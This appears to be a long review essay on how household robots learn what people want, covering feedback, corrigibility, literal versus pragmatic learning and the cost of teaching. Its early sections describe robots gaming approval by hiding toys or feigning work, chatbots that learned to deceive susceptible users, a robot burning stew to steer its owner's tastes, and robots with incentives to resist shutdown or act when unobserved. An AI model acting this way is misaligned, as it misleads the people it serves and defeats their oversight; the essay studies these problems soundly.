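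Take a robot that tidies up toys while its owner is in the next room. To use invented numbers, toys in the toy box are worth 5 to her, toys under the sofa are worth 1, and each minute of disturbance costs 0.1. From the doorway she sees only a clear floor. She assumes there is a 90% chance that the toys are in the box, so she values a clear floor at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, less the disturbance:

| What the robot does | Time | Worth to her | Score she gives |
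|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the toys in the box | 10 minutes | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Puts them in the box, but carries each one past the doorway | 12 minutes | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Pushes them under the sofa | 3 minutes | 0.7 | 4.3 |

A robot that maximises the score she gives it hides the toys under the sofa, at least until she finds them or wonders how it finished so fast. If the sofa were too low for that, the robot would waste two minutes carrying the toys past the door so that she saw it working. Lang and colleagues proved that training on this kind of feedback can lead to either fault.

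In a newer study, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained language-model chatbots on approval from simulated users, and the chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. The problem therefore looks harder to catch than it did with the grasping hand, since an inspector who tried the chatbot would probably see nothing wrong. These results may not carry over to household robots, because the users were simulated and a chatbot has many more ways to flatter someone than a robot has to fake making an espresso.

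One reply is that the robot should treat feedback as evidence of what the person wants rather than try to maximise it. Laidlaw and colleagues give this as an advantage of assistance games, in which the robot's success depends on what the person wants, so it has nothing to gain by fooling her. If the robot knows that she can't see under the sofa, it can infer from a score of 4.3 that she likes clear floors and quick work, but not whether she wants toys under the sofa, because she would have given the same score either way.

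This reply is right in principle, but it is demanding, because the robot must know what she could see from the doorway and what she assumed about the rest. Lang and colleagues found that even with this knowledge, feedback sometimes leaves doubts that more feedback of the same kind cannot remove. Garber and colleagues also cite an analysis of assistance games in which a robot that shares the person's objective can still do better by tampering with what she observes.

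A more practical response is to ask for the mark later. If she scores the tidying on Sunday, after her son has spent the morning looking for his trains, the sofa gets 0.7 and the toy box gets 4.0. But by then the robot has done a week of other chores, so she has to remember which one she is marking. The robot also gets far fewer marks to learn from, and some faults, such as dust behind the fridge, never come to light. Late marks would help most with tidying and cleaning, where hidden faults matter, and would add little for espresso, where the result is easy to see right away.

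### Changing the person instead of the dinner

A robot that learns what someone wants can also affect what that person wants. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, pointed out that a learner that updates its values in response to new information is selecting the values it will end up with. If it can influence that information, it may gain by steering what it learns towards values that are easy to satisfy.

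Suppose a robot heats ready meals perfectly, which scores 9 with someone happy to eat them, but makes a mediocre stew, which scores 4 with someone who wants home cooking. It gives its owner a 50% chance of being either kind of person, so its expected score is 6.5. If it burns the stew on the first two evenings, she may decide that ready meals are good enough. Say this raises the chance that she asks for ready meals from 50% to 90%. If the robot scores itself by what she asks for in the end, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it has an incentive to burn the stew.

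Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) proposed ruling this out by requiring that nothing the robot does may change its average expectation of what it will learn. Asking her which she prefers meets this condition, because the robot thinks each answer is equally likely, so its expectation stays at 50% on average. Burning the stew violates it, because that moves the expectation to 90%. A robot can meet the condition if it treats her wishes as a fact settled before it started cooking, and learning as finding out that fact.

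People's wishes sometimes change for good reasons. A woman might learn to like lentils because the robot cooks them well, and few people would call that manipulation. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of defining alignment for someone whose preferences the machine can influence. Each one either permitted influence that people wouldn't want or made the machine too cautious to be useful. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes a related problem with consent, in which an assistant trained to obtain approval may build up so much trust that people approve things they would otherwise have refused. A robot could then have the woman's permission for everything it does without having respected her wishes.

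These are results from theory and philosophy, and the household versions are speculative. A robot scored on one attempt at a time has little reason to shape someone's taste in food over several months, and Carroll and colleagues found that looking only a short way ahead reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. That is a reason to keep a robot's practice to short tasks that are marked soon afterwards, but it conflicts with the advice to mark the tidying on Sunday. A compromise would be to wait long enough for hidden faults to show, then have someone who hasn't been living with the robot mark the work, such as a visiting relative.

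### When the robot is sure it knows better

The robot with the newspapers waits because it is unsure and because it trusts its owner to decide well. Suppose it assumes instead that she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whichever decision is right:

| Robot's confidence that she has finished with the papers | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Value of waiting, if she errs one time in ten |
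|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.34 |
| 95% | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.39 |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.56 |

If she never errs, waiting for her approval is always at least slightly better than acting at once, although when the robot is 99% confident the advantage is so small that the nuisance of asking her could outweigh it. If she sometimes errs, the robot does better to act at once when its confidence is above about 93%. She is nine times as likely to let it go ahead if she has finished with the papers as if she hasn't, so a single approval raises its confidence from 70% to 95%. That is above the threshold, so next week it throws out the papers without giving her a chance to stop it.

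Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this themselves and consider it correct in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds the same pattern under more general assumptions, allowing any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning that a robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain of what the person wants and considers her irrational.

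The robot can safely stop deferring to the person if its estimates are right. If she errs only one time in fifty, it should keep deferring until its confidence reaches nearly 99%, so a robot that overestimates how often she errs will stop too soon. Her wishes may also have changed. For example, she may have started saving newspapers for her son's papier-mâché, but the robot no longer asks, so it won't find out that way.

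A designer can reduce this problem by having the robot assume that people's wishes change. Suppose the robot assumes a 5% chance each week that she has switched from one habit to the other. A week after her approval, its confidence has fallen from 95% to 91%, which is below the threshold, so it asks again. Spizzirri argues more generally that a formal description of someone's values goes wrong once it stops being revised. The drawback is that the robot asks her about newspapers every week, and asks similar questions about everything else in the house.

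A deeper objection is that uncertainty may not produce lasting deference even in theory. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a sufficiently capable machine that doesn't know what people want would do better to study them until it has learned all it can, and then act on its own conclusions, than to let them switch it off. If it can foresee doing this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now. Making people's behaviour less informative doesn't help, because the machine deferred to them only because it assumed they knew something it didn't. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the essay as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

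This would do no harm if the conclusions were right, because a robot that knew what its owner wanted would rarely need stopping. It can do harm when the robot has learned everything it can from a faulty starting point. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example, adapted here to coffee grinders. Suppose using the electric grinder is worth 2 in an ordinary home and −50 in a home with a sleeping baby, while the hand grinder is worth 1 in both. Half of all homes have a baby. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot values electric grinding near a baby at +54.

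A faulty robot has no reason to obey when its owner tells it to stop. It calculates that electric grinding is worth at least 2 in any home, so it concludes that her order must be a mistake. Learning that there is a baby makes it favor grinding more strongly. One robot in twenty is both faulty and in a home with a baby, and those robots lose 2.5 per home on average, which is more than all the others can gain.

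Carey's first remedy is to program the robot to stop when told, whatever it has concluded about the person's wishes. If owners always ask for the hand grinder and stop any robot that reaches for the electric one, the average rises to 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way round the order, such as by grinding the coffee when its owner is out of the room. Giving the robot extra reward to make up for what it loses by stopping removes most of its incentive to do this, unless avoiding its owner has even a slight benefit of its own.

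Garber and colleagues show that a robot may have reason to bypass a person even if nobody has made a mistake. Their example concerns deleting computer files, but the same numbers fit a worktop. The robot knows whether the bottle of cleaner is mild or strong, and the owner knows whether the worktop is marble or laminate. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Mild cleaner | Strong cleaner |
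|---|---|---|
| Marble | +3 | −5 |
| Laminate | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits for permission, her best policy is to stop it when the worktop is marble and let it clean when the worktop is laminate, which is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits only when the cleaner is strong and cleans without waiting when it is mild, the average rises to 1.75, so she is better off even though she can no longer veto the mild cleaner.

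In this case she could ask what is in the bottle. Garber and colleagues prove that if either of them can pass on everything they know, the other can safely make the decision alone. Partial communication is less reliable, and can even lead the robot to defer less often under the best plan. A robot therefore has a reason to explain what it has seen when it asks for permission.

The theory gives good reasons not to rely on the robot's uncertainty alone, so a household robot should probably have a stop button that cuts power to the motors and doesn't depend on anything the robot has learned. The more worrying versions of these arguments apply only to a robot that can predict its own future learning and plan around its owner, and nobody has reported a household robot doing so. The button also won't protect the jigsaw if she is at work when the robot clears the table.

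### An experiment that would decide the point

Researchers chose the objectives in the physical experiments, and the results on deception and deference come from theory, simulation and chatbots. A trial in real homes could test both sides of the dispute. Each home would get the same model of robot, which would practise the same chores for several months and receive the same number of corrections. In half the homes the robot would copy the corrections, and in the other half it would use them to revise its estimate of what the family wants.

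Before the trial, an interviewer would ask each family about wishes that vary between homes, and keep the answers from the robot. The main test would use chores that involve those wishes but that the robot had never practised. For example, a family that had corrected how the robot handled a jigsaw would later leave out a half-built Lego castle. If both groups got better at their practised chores but only the second group left the castle alone, guided practice would have brought that group's robots closer to what people want, provided that they learned from it in the right way. If neither group left the castle alone, guided practice would have improved only the robots' skill. The trial would need about 80 homes in each group, with one test per home, to detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of robots that passed.

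Researchers could test the objections in the same homes. Families would score some chores right away and again a week later, after looking under the sofa and watching a recording. If the gap between the two scores grew with practice, the robots would be learning to make their work look good. Towards the end, each family would tell the robot to stop doing something it had done a hundred times with their approval. If the robot stopped but did it again the next morning, it would have obeyed the order without learning from it.

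## Do people teach as the theory expects, and should the robot assume so?

In the simulated cooking games, nearly all the benefit came from the person's teaching, but a program chose that person's actions. People at home have no program to pick the most informative demonstration for them. A robot can infer a lot from small details, such as a detour to a cupboard, if people teach well by instinct. Otherwise, it will draw lessons from things they did for no particular reason.

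### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people act differently when they want someone to learn from them. Their opening example is cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner may just rinse her hands after touching the raw meat. If a beginner is watching, she may wash them slowly and thoroughly, so that he realises raw chicken mustn't touch other food. They describe such a teacher with this formula:

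P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

R is the reward function the teacher wants to teach, and j is one demonstration she could give. P_observing(R | j) is the probability an observer would give R after seeing j, if he assumed she was only doing the task. The sum is over all the demonstrations she could give. α sets how hard she tries to be clear. When α is zero, she picks a demonstration at random, and when it is very high, she almost always picks the clearest one.

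Suppose a quick rinse would leave the beginner 60% sure that raw chicken is dangerous, and a thorough wash would leave him 90% sure. With α at 1, the teacher washes thoroughly with a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. With α at 5, the probability rises to 0.88. The formula has no term for effort, so it suits a teacher with time to spare.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. The researchers told everyone where the reward was. They paid some people for reaching it and asked the others to show a partner where it was, with a bonus that depended on how well the partner then did. Any route revealed the goal once the person reached it, but some made it clearer along the way. For example, one goal lay above another in the lower right, so a person who went right first could have been heading for either, while one who went up first was clearly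 heading for the upper goal. For each of two goals, people who were showing took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task.

The second experiment, with 58 people, used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points when stepped on, which made eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Some played only for their own points, while others also earned the points that a learner won on a different grid after watching them. The people who were showing a learner visited more of the safe colours and often walked back and forth between them. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times for those playing only for their own points.

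Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard, literal IRL program. The program learned the tiles' true values better from the paths of people who were showing. This is the best evidence that ordinary people can give instructive demonstrations, which earlier experiments had only simulated, and that a literal robot benefits from them.

However, the experimenters had asked and paid these people to demonstrate. The extra steps in their detours also carried no penalty, and both groups won about the same number of points. People teach less carefully in other settings. In Sumers and colleagues' shape-collecting game, most demonstrations were just attempts to score as many points as possible.

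People also want to do more than choose a good demonstration. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help each robot learn. One robot was learning to clean a floor without hitting the vases, and the other was learning to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. The 204 answers included praise and criticism, corrections, demonstrations, and information such as a map of the room. Some people said they would deliberately hold back, and one said they would avoid moving anything once the robot had started to learn the best path.

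That last answer is a problem for a robot that treats inaction as a signal. In the cooking games, a person waited to signal that she wanted a sandwich, but a real person may wait to see whether the robot can manage alone.

The participants said what they would do but did not teach a robot. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because they think people who teach a live robot compensate for its faults, which hides how they would naturally teach. That is a good reason for psychologists to use videos, but a household robot will have to learn from people who have already adapted to it.

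### Which mistake is worse

A robot can misread a person in two ways. It can take a lesson for ordinary behaviour, or ordinary behaviour for a lesson. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which is worse. Write H₀ for a person who just does the task and H₁ for one who teaches, R₀ for the literal robot and R₁ for the pragmatic one, and U for the score that a pair earns together. In any game where both share the same score,

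U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes three lines:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a person who teaches.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because teaching, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as just doing the task.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is by definition the best response to a person who just does the task.

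Even if a person teaches imperfectly, a literal robot learning from her always does at least as well as a pragmatic robot learning from someone who isn't teaching, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse.

The paper's example concerns a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always fine and gives "allowed" a probability of one half. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always uses the grass, to show that it's fine. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. The robot now sees her take the pavement. For the literal robot, the probability that grass is allowed becomes

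0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

The pragmatic robot assumes that she would never have taken the pavement if grass were allowed, so its probability becomes

0.5 × 0 / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0

If she was teaching, the pragmatic robot is right and the literal robot is too unsure. More evidence would fix this, as five walks on the pavement would bring the literal robot's belief in "allowed" down to 3%. If she was just walking, the pragmatic robot is certain of something that may be false. If she crosses the lawn the next day, Bayes' rule gives it zero divided by zero, because it has ruled out "allowed" and assumes that nobody crosses forbidden grass. Real programs avoid this by allowing for some random behaviour, but they can still be much too confident.

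Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot may be the safer choice. Their ranking alone doesn't establish this, because it compares pairs with different people in them. A manufacturer chooses the robot but not the customer, so what matters is how the two robots do with the same person. Suppose the robot is carrying laundry, and a shortcut across the lawn is worth 3 to its owner if grass is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, while the pavement is worth 0. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot values the shortcut at 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 and takes it. The pragmatic robot stays on the pavement. If grass is allowed in half of all gardens, the average results are:

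| | She teaches | She is just walking |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These numbers follow the ranking, but the pragmatic robot gains 0.50 with a teacher and loses only 0.25 with someone who is just walking. The pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than a third of people teach. With other values the threshold could be much higher, so the choice of robot depends on how people really behave.

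### A test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan took the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and had both robots guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. When they simulated people who taught exactly as the theory describes, the pragmatic robot guessed more accurately than the literal one. With the real demonstrations, the literal robot did at least as well, even when people were trying to teach. Its lead was not statistically significant, and there were only about 30 people in each group, so the test doesn't show that a literal robot is better. But the pragmatic robot's expected advantage did not appear, even though the researchers had used settings that earlier work had fitted to these same people.

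One reason is that some of the teachers didn't teach as the theory expects. Only 70.0% of them fitted the theory's description of teaching better than its description of just doing the task. Of the people who were just doing the task, 89.7% fitted the description of doing the task better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest did not, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

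This explains only part of the result, since the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. The real teachers must have departed from the theory in other ways, and Milli and Dragan don't know what those ways were. They think the literal robot's main advantage is that it copes better with such departures.

The researchers also tried to fix the pragmatic robot by giving it a more realistic model, in which a person mixes teaching with just doing the task from one step to the next. An even mix predicted people's moves far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about the reward function did not improve.

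A model can even predict behaviour better and infer aims worse. Milli and Dragan prove this with an abstract example of nine observations, which might be nine mornings in different kitchens:

| What the person wants | Hand grinder | Instant coffee | Electric grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2 mornings | 1 morning | 0 mornings |
| Speed | 0 mornings | 2 mornings | 4 mornings |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. It assumes that people who want speed choose instant coffee a third of the time and the electric grinder two thirds of the time. Model B differs only in swapping those two proportions. Model A is the better predictor, because it makes what happened on the nine mornings four times as probable as Model B does.

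The robot, however, has to work backwards from the coffee to the wish. Either grinder gives the wish away under both models, so only the three mornings with instant coffee matter. On those, model A considers both wishes equally likely, while model B gives speed a probability of two thirds. Two of the three people did want speed. The probability of getting all three right is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125 with model A and 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148 with model B. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in the second product, which would reverse the result, but its own table of probabilities gives 0.148.)

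Model B does better because its mistake offsets another one, the robot's initial assumption that the two wishes were equally common. In fact, people wanted speed on six of the nine mornings. Correcting only one of the two mistakes can make the answer worse. This is a problem for robot makers, who can easily check whether a model predicts what people do next but can check its inferences about what people want only if they already know the answer.

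### When a literal robot can't be steered

Lazarski and Fisac replied in July 2026 with *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where they argue that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what she wants. Fisac had earlier helped introduce the pragmatic robot.

In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Both shapes start with two stacked blocks. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

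Suppose she wants the wide shape, and the robot starts with a belief of b that she does. Her only correct move is to put her block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape might do the same, since either position would suit her, and the literal robot expects her to choose the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape is at most

b / (b + (1 − b) / 2) = 2b / (1 + b)

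This is the pavement calculation with a different starting belief. If b is 0.25, the result is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes sure that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. The robot therefore builds the tall shape whatever she does, and this holds whenever b is below one third, however reliable the robot takes her to be.

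A pragmatic robot escapes because it considers what her move would do to a literal robot. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one −1. If the literal robot is slightly erratic, with β at 1, its partner can expect these scores:

| What she wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape would do better to put her block on top, because that removes the robot's doubt. A block at the side therefore signals that she wants the wide shape. If she always reasons this way, a robot that expects her to becomes certain she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before.

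She has to be quite consistent, though. By the paper's formulas, with b at 0.25, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief to only about 0.40 if her β is 1. If her β is 2, the belief reaches 0.55, which is just enough for the robot to build the right shape.

The general result also requires that every possible goal have an action that signals it and no other goal, and that the person lose nothing by giving the signal. The paperclip example fails the second condition, because the person gave up a little of her own output to teach the robot. The guarantee of an optimal result also assumes that both players are fully rational. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so they haven't shown that a person who wanted the tall shape would think of putting her block on top.

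The example also ends after one informative move. If the literal robot saw a second piece of evidence as strong as the first, its belief would rise from 0.40 to 0.57 and it would switch to the wide shape. A household robot usually has another chance to learn the next day, and its owner can tell it what she wants, so the argument matters most for mistakes that happen quickly and are hard to undo.

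Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge the doubt that Milli and Dragan raised, but reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. A pragmatic robot also responds to things people didn't mean as signals. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape, as the robot assumes. The share of correct shapes would be:

| | She teaches | She just builds |
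|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 62.5% |
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |

When people just build, half of those who want the tall shape happen to put their block at the side, and the pragmatic robot misreads them. It still does better overall than the literal robot if more than a third of people teach. That threshold rises to 78% if only a tenth of people want the wide shape. But the literal robot makes all its mistakes with people who want the less common shape, and they never get it. A manufacturer that counts satisfied customers might accept this, but it is much harder to defend in a robot that belongs to one of those people.

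### What a lesson leaves out

A learner who believes that someone is teaching also draws conclusions from what she doesn't show. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, found this in young children. They built a toy from coloured pipes that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. For some of the 85 children in the first experiment, an adult announced that she would show how the toy worked, made it squeak, and left them to play. For others she broke off after the squeak because she had forgotten something, or made the toy squeak as if by accident, or showed them nothing:

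| What the adult did | Kinds of action the child tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Found it "by accident" | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The children who had a complete lesson explored less and found fewer of the toy's other functions. Bonawitz and colleagues consider this rational. A helpful teacher who knew that the toy also lit up would have said so, so her silence is evidence that it doesn't. The inference fails if she was called away or doesn't know the toy well, and the children seemed to allow for that.

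A pragmatic robot reasons as these children did. If its owner shows it how to brew coffee and never mentions the button with the steam symbol, it may conclude that the button does nothing useful. A literal robot would not conclude this, so it would still have a reason to ask. As with the loose pot handle, the robot can infer little from the owner's silence unless she meant the lesson to be complete.

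The children's judgement about when to draw the inference would be useful to a robot. In a second experiment with 64 children, those who overheard the adult teaching another child found 0.75 other functions on average, close to the 0.50 for those she taught directly. Those who overheard her teaching a parent found 1.31. The children apparently assumed that a lesson for another child would suit them too, but that one for an adult might leave things out. A robot that overhears a woman teaching her six-year-old son to make coffee should likewise allow for omissions. She may skip the steam button because he could burn himself, so the robot shouldn't infer that the button doesn't work.

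The effect depends on how the adult teaches. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, partly replicated it with 148 preschoolers. Children who saw an adult demonstrate a function tried fewer kinds of action and found fewer functions than children who were simply given the toy. Neither number fell significantly when children found the first function alone and the adult then said that this was how to play with the toy. It is uncertain whether this applies to robots, but the result suggests letting the robot try the machine before showing it anything.

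*A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* argues that people can also soften the effect of a lesson by stating their intentions. For example, a teacher could say, "This makes the coffee, and I'll show you the other buttons another day." Saying so takes a few seconds and would keep a pragmatic robot from ruling out the other buttons.

### Working out how each person teaches

A robot doesn't have to settle in advance whether its owner is teaching. Losey and O’Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that it infer this along with what she wants:

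new b(θ, φ) ∝ old b(θ, φ) × π(u | x, θ, φ)

Here θ is what she wants, φ is how she teaches, and b is the robot's belief about the two together. π is the probability that someone who wants θ and teaches according to φ would take action u in situation x.

On the lawn, the robot would consider four possibilities: grass is allowed or forbidden, and she is teaching or just walking. It gives each a probability of one quarter. When she takes the pavement, the probability that grass is allowed becomes

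(0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.2

This lies between the literal robot's one third and the pragmatic robot's zero. If she crosses the lawn the next day, the only remaining possibility is that grass is allowed and she was just walking the day before. The robot has then corrected its mistake and learned not to read too much into her choice of route.

Losey and O'Malley simulated a robot that sorts screws into long and short after a person points to one short screw. Some people point to the longest screw that still counts as short, while others pick any short screw at random. A robot that inferred how each person was choosing made fewer errors over repeated rounds than one that assumed everyone chose the same way. This held even when 90% of people pointed to the longest short screw and the robot initially treated both habits as equally common.

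A larger test used simulated people who demonstrated routes on a grid, with a bias towards squares of high or low reward. Inferring the bias lost less reward than assuming a fixed one in all nine combinations of task size and human consistency, with 100 simulated people in each. But the only fixed assumptions tested were that everyone was as biased as possible in one direction or the other. The test didn't include the ordinary literal robot, which assumes no bias and is the most important comparison here.

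No real people took part, and the method assumes that a person's way of teaching stays the same, which it probably won't in a home. A woman may demonstrate carefully on Sunday and rush on Monday, and a robot that decided on Sunday that she was a teacher would misread what she did on Monday. Losey and O'Malley suggest letting the robot gradually forget old evidence, but her habits may change with her mood faster than the robot can relearn them. It could look for signs that she is teaching at that moment, such as whether she turns to face it or says "watch this".

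Milli and Dragan are more pessimistic. They report that estimating how much each person teaches made no difference, but the results they give are for a robot that assumed the same mixture for everyone. Their data therefore don't show whether estimating the mixture for each person would help.

People can also teach one thing well and another badly in the same demonstration, as in Merker and colleagues' example of the cup and the laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has the robot record which features the person taught reliably, then ask her to choose between pairs of movements that differ in the other features. This is easier for the robot than deciding whether she is "a teacher", and it doesn't require her to follow a particular theory of teaching.

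On present evidence, a household robot should assume that people are just doing a task unless they make it clear that they are showing it something. Even then, it should treat what they do as only somewhat stronger evidence than usual, and should not assume that every detail is meant to teach it something. In the study by Ho and colleagues, about three in ten of the people who were asked and paid to teach looked more like people just doing the task.

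### Reading the same lessons three ways

A larger version of Milli and Dragan's test would answer much of the question cheaply. Researchers would first ask several hundred people how they want a few chores done, then film them doing those chores, sometimes alone and sometimes with a robot they knew was learning. The researchers would give the same recordings to a literal program, a pragmatic one and one that infers each person's way of teaching, then compare the programs' conclusions with the interviews. The recordings would also show how often people teach when nobody has asked them to, which neither Ho and colleagues nor Milli and Dragan measured.

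Recordings can't show how people adapt to a robot, so a smaller group would have to teach one of the three live robots for several weeks. Each person should have at least one wish that the robot considers unlikely at the start, because Lazarski and Fisac expect the literal robot to fail on such wishes. If people with unusual wishes got what they wanted from the pragmatic robot but kept failing with the literal one, that would be a strong reason to build pragmatic robots, even if those robots made slightly more mistakes with everyone else. If people soon found a way to correct the literal robot, perhaps just by telling it, there would be little reason to have a robot guess at hidden lessons.

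## What teaching costs people at home

The first argument for learning by watching was that it saves the household time. Someone who prefers this method can agree that lessons work but object that they aren't worth the trouble.

Minutes of teaching are only one of the costs, however, and watching doesn't escape the others:

| Cost | Robot that watches | Robot that people teach |
|---|---|---|
| Time before it starts work | None, unless someone has to wear a camera | Lessons, demonstrations and answers |
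| Failed learning | The family may not find out until the robot acts | A lesson may be wasted, though a good one shows what went wrong |
| Supervision | Someone has to check its first attempts | The lesson covers some of this |
| Privacy | The camera runs through ordinary life | The camera can run only during lessons, but a remote teacher sees the home |

### When a lesson pays for itself

Suppose laying the table takes a woman m minutes. If the robot succeeds, she saves all of them. If it fails, she lays the table herself and also spends f minutes clearing up. With a probability of success p, the robot saves her on average

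p × m − (1 − p) × f

minutes per meal. To use invented values, let m be 3 and f be 2:

| Chance that the robot succeeds | Minutes saved per meal | Meals to repay a 40-minute lesson | Meals to repay an 80-minute lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.25 | Never | Never |
| 60% | 1.0 | 40 | 80 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 16 | 32 |

A robot that succeeds 35% of the time takes a little of its owner's time at every meal, even if it learned by watching, without a lesson. Reliability matters more than the length of the lesson. If 40 minutes of teaching raises its success rate to 60% and 80 minutes raises it to 90%, the owner recovers the time spent teaching sooner with the longer lesson.

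Over a year of daily dinners, a 40-minute lesson is worth giving if it raises the robot's success rate by just over two percentage points. For a chore that comes up ten times a year, the lesson would have to raise the rate by 80 points. Watching doesn't help much with rare chores either, so a few spoken words are probably the best choice for them.

Supervising the robot can use up the time it saves. If she has to watch it for one minute per meal, the robot that succeeds 60% of the time saves her no time. If she has to stand beside it for three minutes, she gains nothing over laying the table herself.

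### Guiding the arm by hand

The value of a lesson depends on how well ordinary people teach. Many experiments test this by having people move a robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot records the movement.

At the University of Waterloo, 28 students taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, in five sessions on different days. In each session, they moved its arm to push clutter such as paper clips off two boards on a table, then to wipe two areas of a whiteboard. Nobody told them how to guide the arm, and no experimenter was in the room. On average, they cleaned 78.5% of the area in the first session and 91.2% in the fifth, and they worked faster.

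Students varied widely around the averages. Nine did well at the table from the start and fifteen improved, but four never got above 67.5% in any session there. Teaching became only slightly less tiring. After allowing for other factors, the students' ratings of effort fell by about 19 points per session on a 1,000-point scale, or about 7% of the scale over the whole study. Their ratings of mental and physical demand didn't change significantly. All the students were between 18 and 31, and an older group might have included more people who struggled.

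People who teach a robot improve slowly with practice if the robot gives them no useful feedback. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help with 48 people. Each person taught a robot arm to set a table for two people with different preferences, and to mix potting soil from sand, lime and manure. They first divided each job into skills, such as moving to the sand bucket or scooping, and then guided the arm through each skill once. They had up to 40 minutes for each job.

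Everyone could replay what they had taught on the real robot. Some also got comments from a language model, mainly on how they had divided up the job. Others wore a headset that showed a simulated robot applying the skill to several objects in the room, so that they could see whether a scoop that worked in the sand would also work in the lime. A third group had both kinds of help, and a fourth had neither. The researchers scored the robot on the share of steps it completed, such as closing its gripper on a fork:

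| Help for the teacher | Tasks known during teaching | New tasks | Known tasks, objects moved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 18% | 6% | 19% |
| Headset | 43% | 28% | 25% | 32% |
| Language model | 46% | 32% | 16% | 31% |
| Both | 66% | 57% | 44% | 56% |

The difference between both kinds of help and neither is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The column for moved objects is the most relevant to a kitchen, where people don't put forks back in exactly the same place. Without help, people taught skills that almost completely failed when objects were moved.

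People with both kinds of help spent longer teaching than those with neither, but the extra time is probably worthwhile for a daily chore like laying the table. Those with both also predicted more accurately how well the robot would do, so at home they would have a better idea of when to keep teaching and when to stop. But even the robot they taught completed little more than half the steps, which would leave the table only partly laid. The experiment paid participants $40 for two and a half hours, whereas an owner would spend this time unpaid after buying the robot.

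Comments on the demonstrations from a vision-language model didn't improve the teaching, partly because the model sometimes misidentified objects. People who more often replayed skills on the real robot reported a higher workload and less trust. The replays may have caused this, or people may have replayed skills more because their lessons were going badly.

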